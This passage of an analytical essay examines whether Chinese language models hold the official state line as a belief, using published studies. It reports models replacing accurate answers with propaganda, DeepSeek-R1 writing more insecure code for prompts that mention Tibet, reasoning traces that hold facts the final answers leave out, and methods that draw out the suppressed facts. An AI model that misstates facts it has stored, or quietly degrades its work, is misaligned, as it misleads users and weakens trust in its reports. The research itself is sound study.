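| Kimi K2 Thinking | Official talking points that its answers agree with | 26% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Answers about other countries in which material about China displaces much of the answer | 83% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | As for Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 35% |
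| GLM-5 | As for Kimi K2.5 | 62% | 8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | As for Kimi K2.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

The first row comes from TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, which reports CAISI's results, and the second comes from a later CAISI evaluation. The remaining rows come from CEIAS and cover its ten most sensitive topics. The studies counted different things, so the useful comparison is between the two languages within each row.

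The language of a question doesn't always affect a model's answer, as Qwen 3.5 shows. *Controlling information in the age of AI* also reports that Chinese chatbots gave almost the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin, across about 30 topics. Findings on whether language matters may disagree because the models, the questions or the filters on each service differ.

In most of the models in the table, neither the official account nor the accurate one has the first mark of factual belief, because the official account replaces the accurate one when the question is in Chinese. The official account would be a secondary attitude only if the accurate one stayed active in the background, and changing the language of the question can't show whether it does.

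### Answers about Australia and Taiwan

CEIAS, a research institute in Slovakia, asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 places. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then said that China upholds peaceful development under the Communist Party. Questions about human rights or political opposition in other countries often drew similar answers, whatever the country's relations with China, while questions about cuisine and geography almost never did. These frequencies are rough, because another language model scored the answers and each model answered each question only once per language.

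The official line therefore appears well beyond questions about China, but the model is only replacing one answer with another, which isn't cognitive governance. A governing belief would serve as a premise in reasoning about other subjects, and China's commitment to peaceful development implies nothing about Australia.

CEIAS also reports that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1 more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt included politically sensitive details, such as that the code was for use in Tibet. The details influenced the code even though no official claim about Tibet implies that a program should be insecure.

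Qwen's answer about Taiwan comes closer to governance. When CEIAS asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, the answer began by calling the island an inalienable part of China, then described its food as an important component of Chinese cuisine. The second statement draws on the first, but the answer included that premise explicitly, whereas a governing belief also guides inferences when it is unstated.

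Researchers could test for that by asking a model to continue a story about a surgeon who starts a night shift in central Beijing on 3 June 1989. If the ward fills with gunshot victims, the model is drawing on what it has learned about the killings. If the night is quiet, the official line might be shaping the story, or the model might just not have connected the date with the killings. A matching story set in Gwangju in May 1980, when South Korean soldiers killed protesters, would show how often the model misses such connections.

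### More accurate answers without new evidence

Apparently no one has published a test of whether evidence moves a model away from an official claim. However, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) describes methods that produced more accurate answers without presenting evidence. The researchers selected 90 questions on censored subjects that a Qwen3 model often answered falsely, and compiled more than 1,500 facts that accurate answers could include. Across ten pooled answers to each question, a smaller Qwen3 model gave 26% of the facts by default and 73% under the most effective method. None of the methods supplied information about the censored subjects, so the model must already have stored these facts. No method removed every false answer.

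The 26% is a poor measure of the model's general accuracy, because Casademunt and colleagues deliberately chose questions that produced falsehoods. The important result is the rise to 73%. It resembles the improvement seen when researchers paid partisans for correct answers, because in both cases the answers got better without any new learning about the subject.

The result therefore can't show whether the official claim is vulnerable to evidence. To find out, researchers could give a model an eyewitness report that contradicts the claim. In a second copy of the conversation, they would give it a report on an equally sensitive but unrelated subject. They need the second report because any sensitive document might trigger a refusal. If the model drops the claim only when given the eyewitness report, the evidence is probably responsible.

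### Suppressed knowledge, a second attitude or conflicting texts

The recovered facts are easiest to explain if the model has a record of what happened that training keeps out of most answers. Casademunt and colleagues also showed the Qwen3 models their own answers as if another model had written them. The models identified the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did. But when asked directly whether its last answer was inaccurate, the smaller model said yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones. It therefore told true from false better when the answer seemed to be another model's. CEIAS describes a similar split in a 2025 study by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, who found sensitive facts in DeepSeek's written reasoning that its final answers left out or reworded.

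Van Leeuwen's ideologue can have a factual belief that conflicts with his credence, so a model with a suppressed record could also have a credence that conflicts with it. Finding the record therefore doesn't show whether the official answer expresses a credence or is closer to an insincere survey answer. One way to look for a credence is to see whether the model elaborates freely on the official account, as Jonathan Edwards did on the Bible's angry God. CEIAS instead found a handful of stock phrases, such as "win-win cooperation", recurring across models and countries, and a model can repeat a phrase without having any further attitude to it. A model that invented new details in support of the official account, and kept to them when the subject came up again, would be better evidence of a credence.

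The third explanation is that models learn conflicting accounts from their training texts and never settle on one. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large public training set shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had written or selected. The share was between 3% and 24% among documents that mention political leaders and institutions. They then trained Llama 2, an American model, on 6,400 articles scripted by the state and asked it about Chinese politics in Chinese. Almost 80% of the time, its answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's.

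This can explain why American models also lean towards the official line in Chinese. According to Osmonbekov, the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than the English one in 88.2% of comparisons for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o. Those are older models, but Messing, one of the researchers, reports that newer ones complete distinctive phrases from state media at higher rates. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes similar evidence from an audit of DeepSeek, whose answers about the war in Ukraine were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, while several of its Russian answers endorsed the Kremlin's claims. Chinese rules don't obviously require that difference, so Russian training texts are a more likely source.

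Pan and Xu found that the language of a question affected refusals less than where the model came from, so conflicting texts are a poor explanation of the refusals. They add that their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the difference. An early version of ChatGLM, released before the 2023 rules took effect, had the lowest refusal rate of the four Chinese models, though its academic origins might also explain this.

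Conflicting training texts also don't easily explain why encouraging a model to be honest in general, without giving it any information about China, should make it favour the accurate account. Training to suppress certain answers probably accounts for most of the Chinese models' refusals and some of their false statements, while state media in the training texts probably accounts for part of the bias they share with American models.

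Researchers could test which explanation fits a particular claim by having the model judge the same answer in Chinese and in English, again as if another model had written it. If the model has a settled record, it should call the answer false in both languages, but if it has only conflicting texts, its verdict should tend to change with the language.

### Loyalty and belonging

None of these studies shows that a model treats the official account as virtuous to hold or as a mark of belonging, and one result suggests that loyalty doesn't explain the refusals. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the Chinese models refused 23.6% of requests to express support for a government, but 53.7% of requests to help organise people in support of one. These averages include foreign and invented governments, so the second figure was almost certainly higher for China alone. Someone loyal to a government would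 normally be willing to organise support for it. The refusals make more sense as caution about collective action of any kind, which earlier research also identified as a main target of Chinese censorship.

The comparison also fails for group belonging. People who repeat a doubtful claim can earn their group's trust, but when a model repeats the official line, the company benefits because it needs approval to operate. A closer human parallel may be a museum guide who recites a script that her employer must get approved by the authorities. Visitors can learn from the script what the authorities require, but not whether the guide believes it.

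Researchers could look for something more like group loyalty by varying the political views a user states before asking for help with unrelated work. If the model did more careful work for users who repeated the official account than for equally polite users who rejected it, it would be favouring its own side, as people often do. The insecure code for Tibet is not clear evidence of this, because a sensitive word could disrupt a model's work whichever side the user was on.
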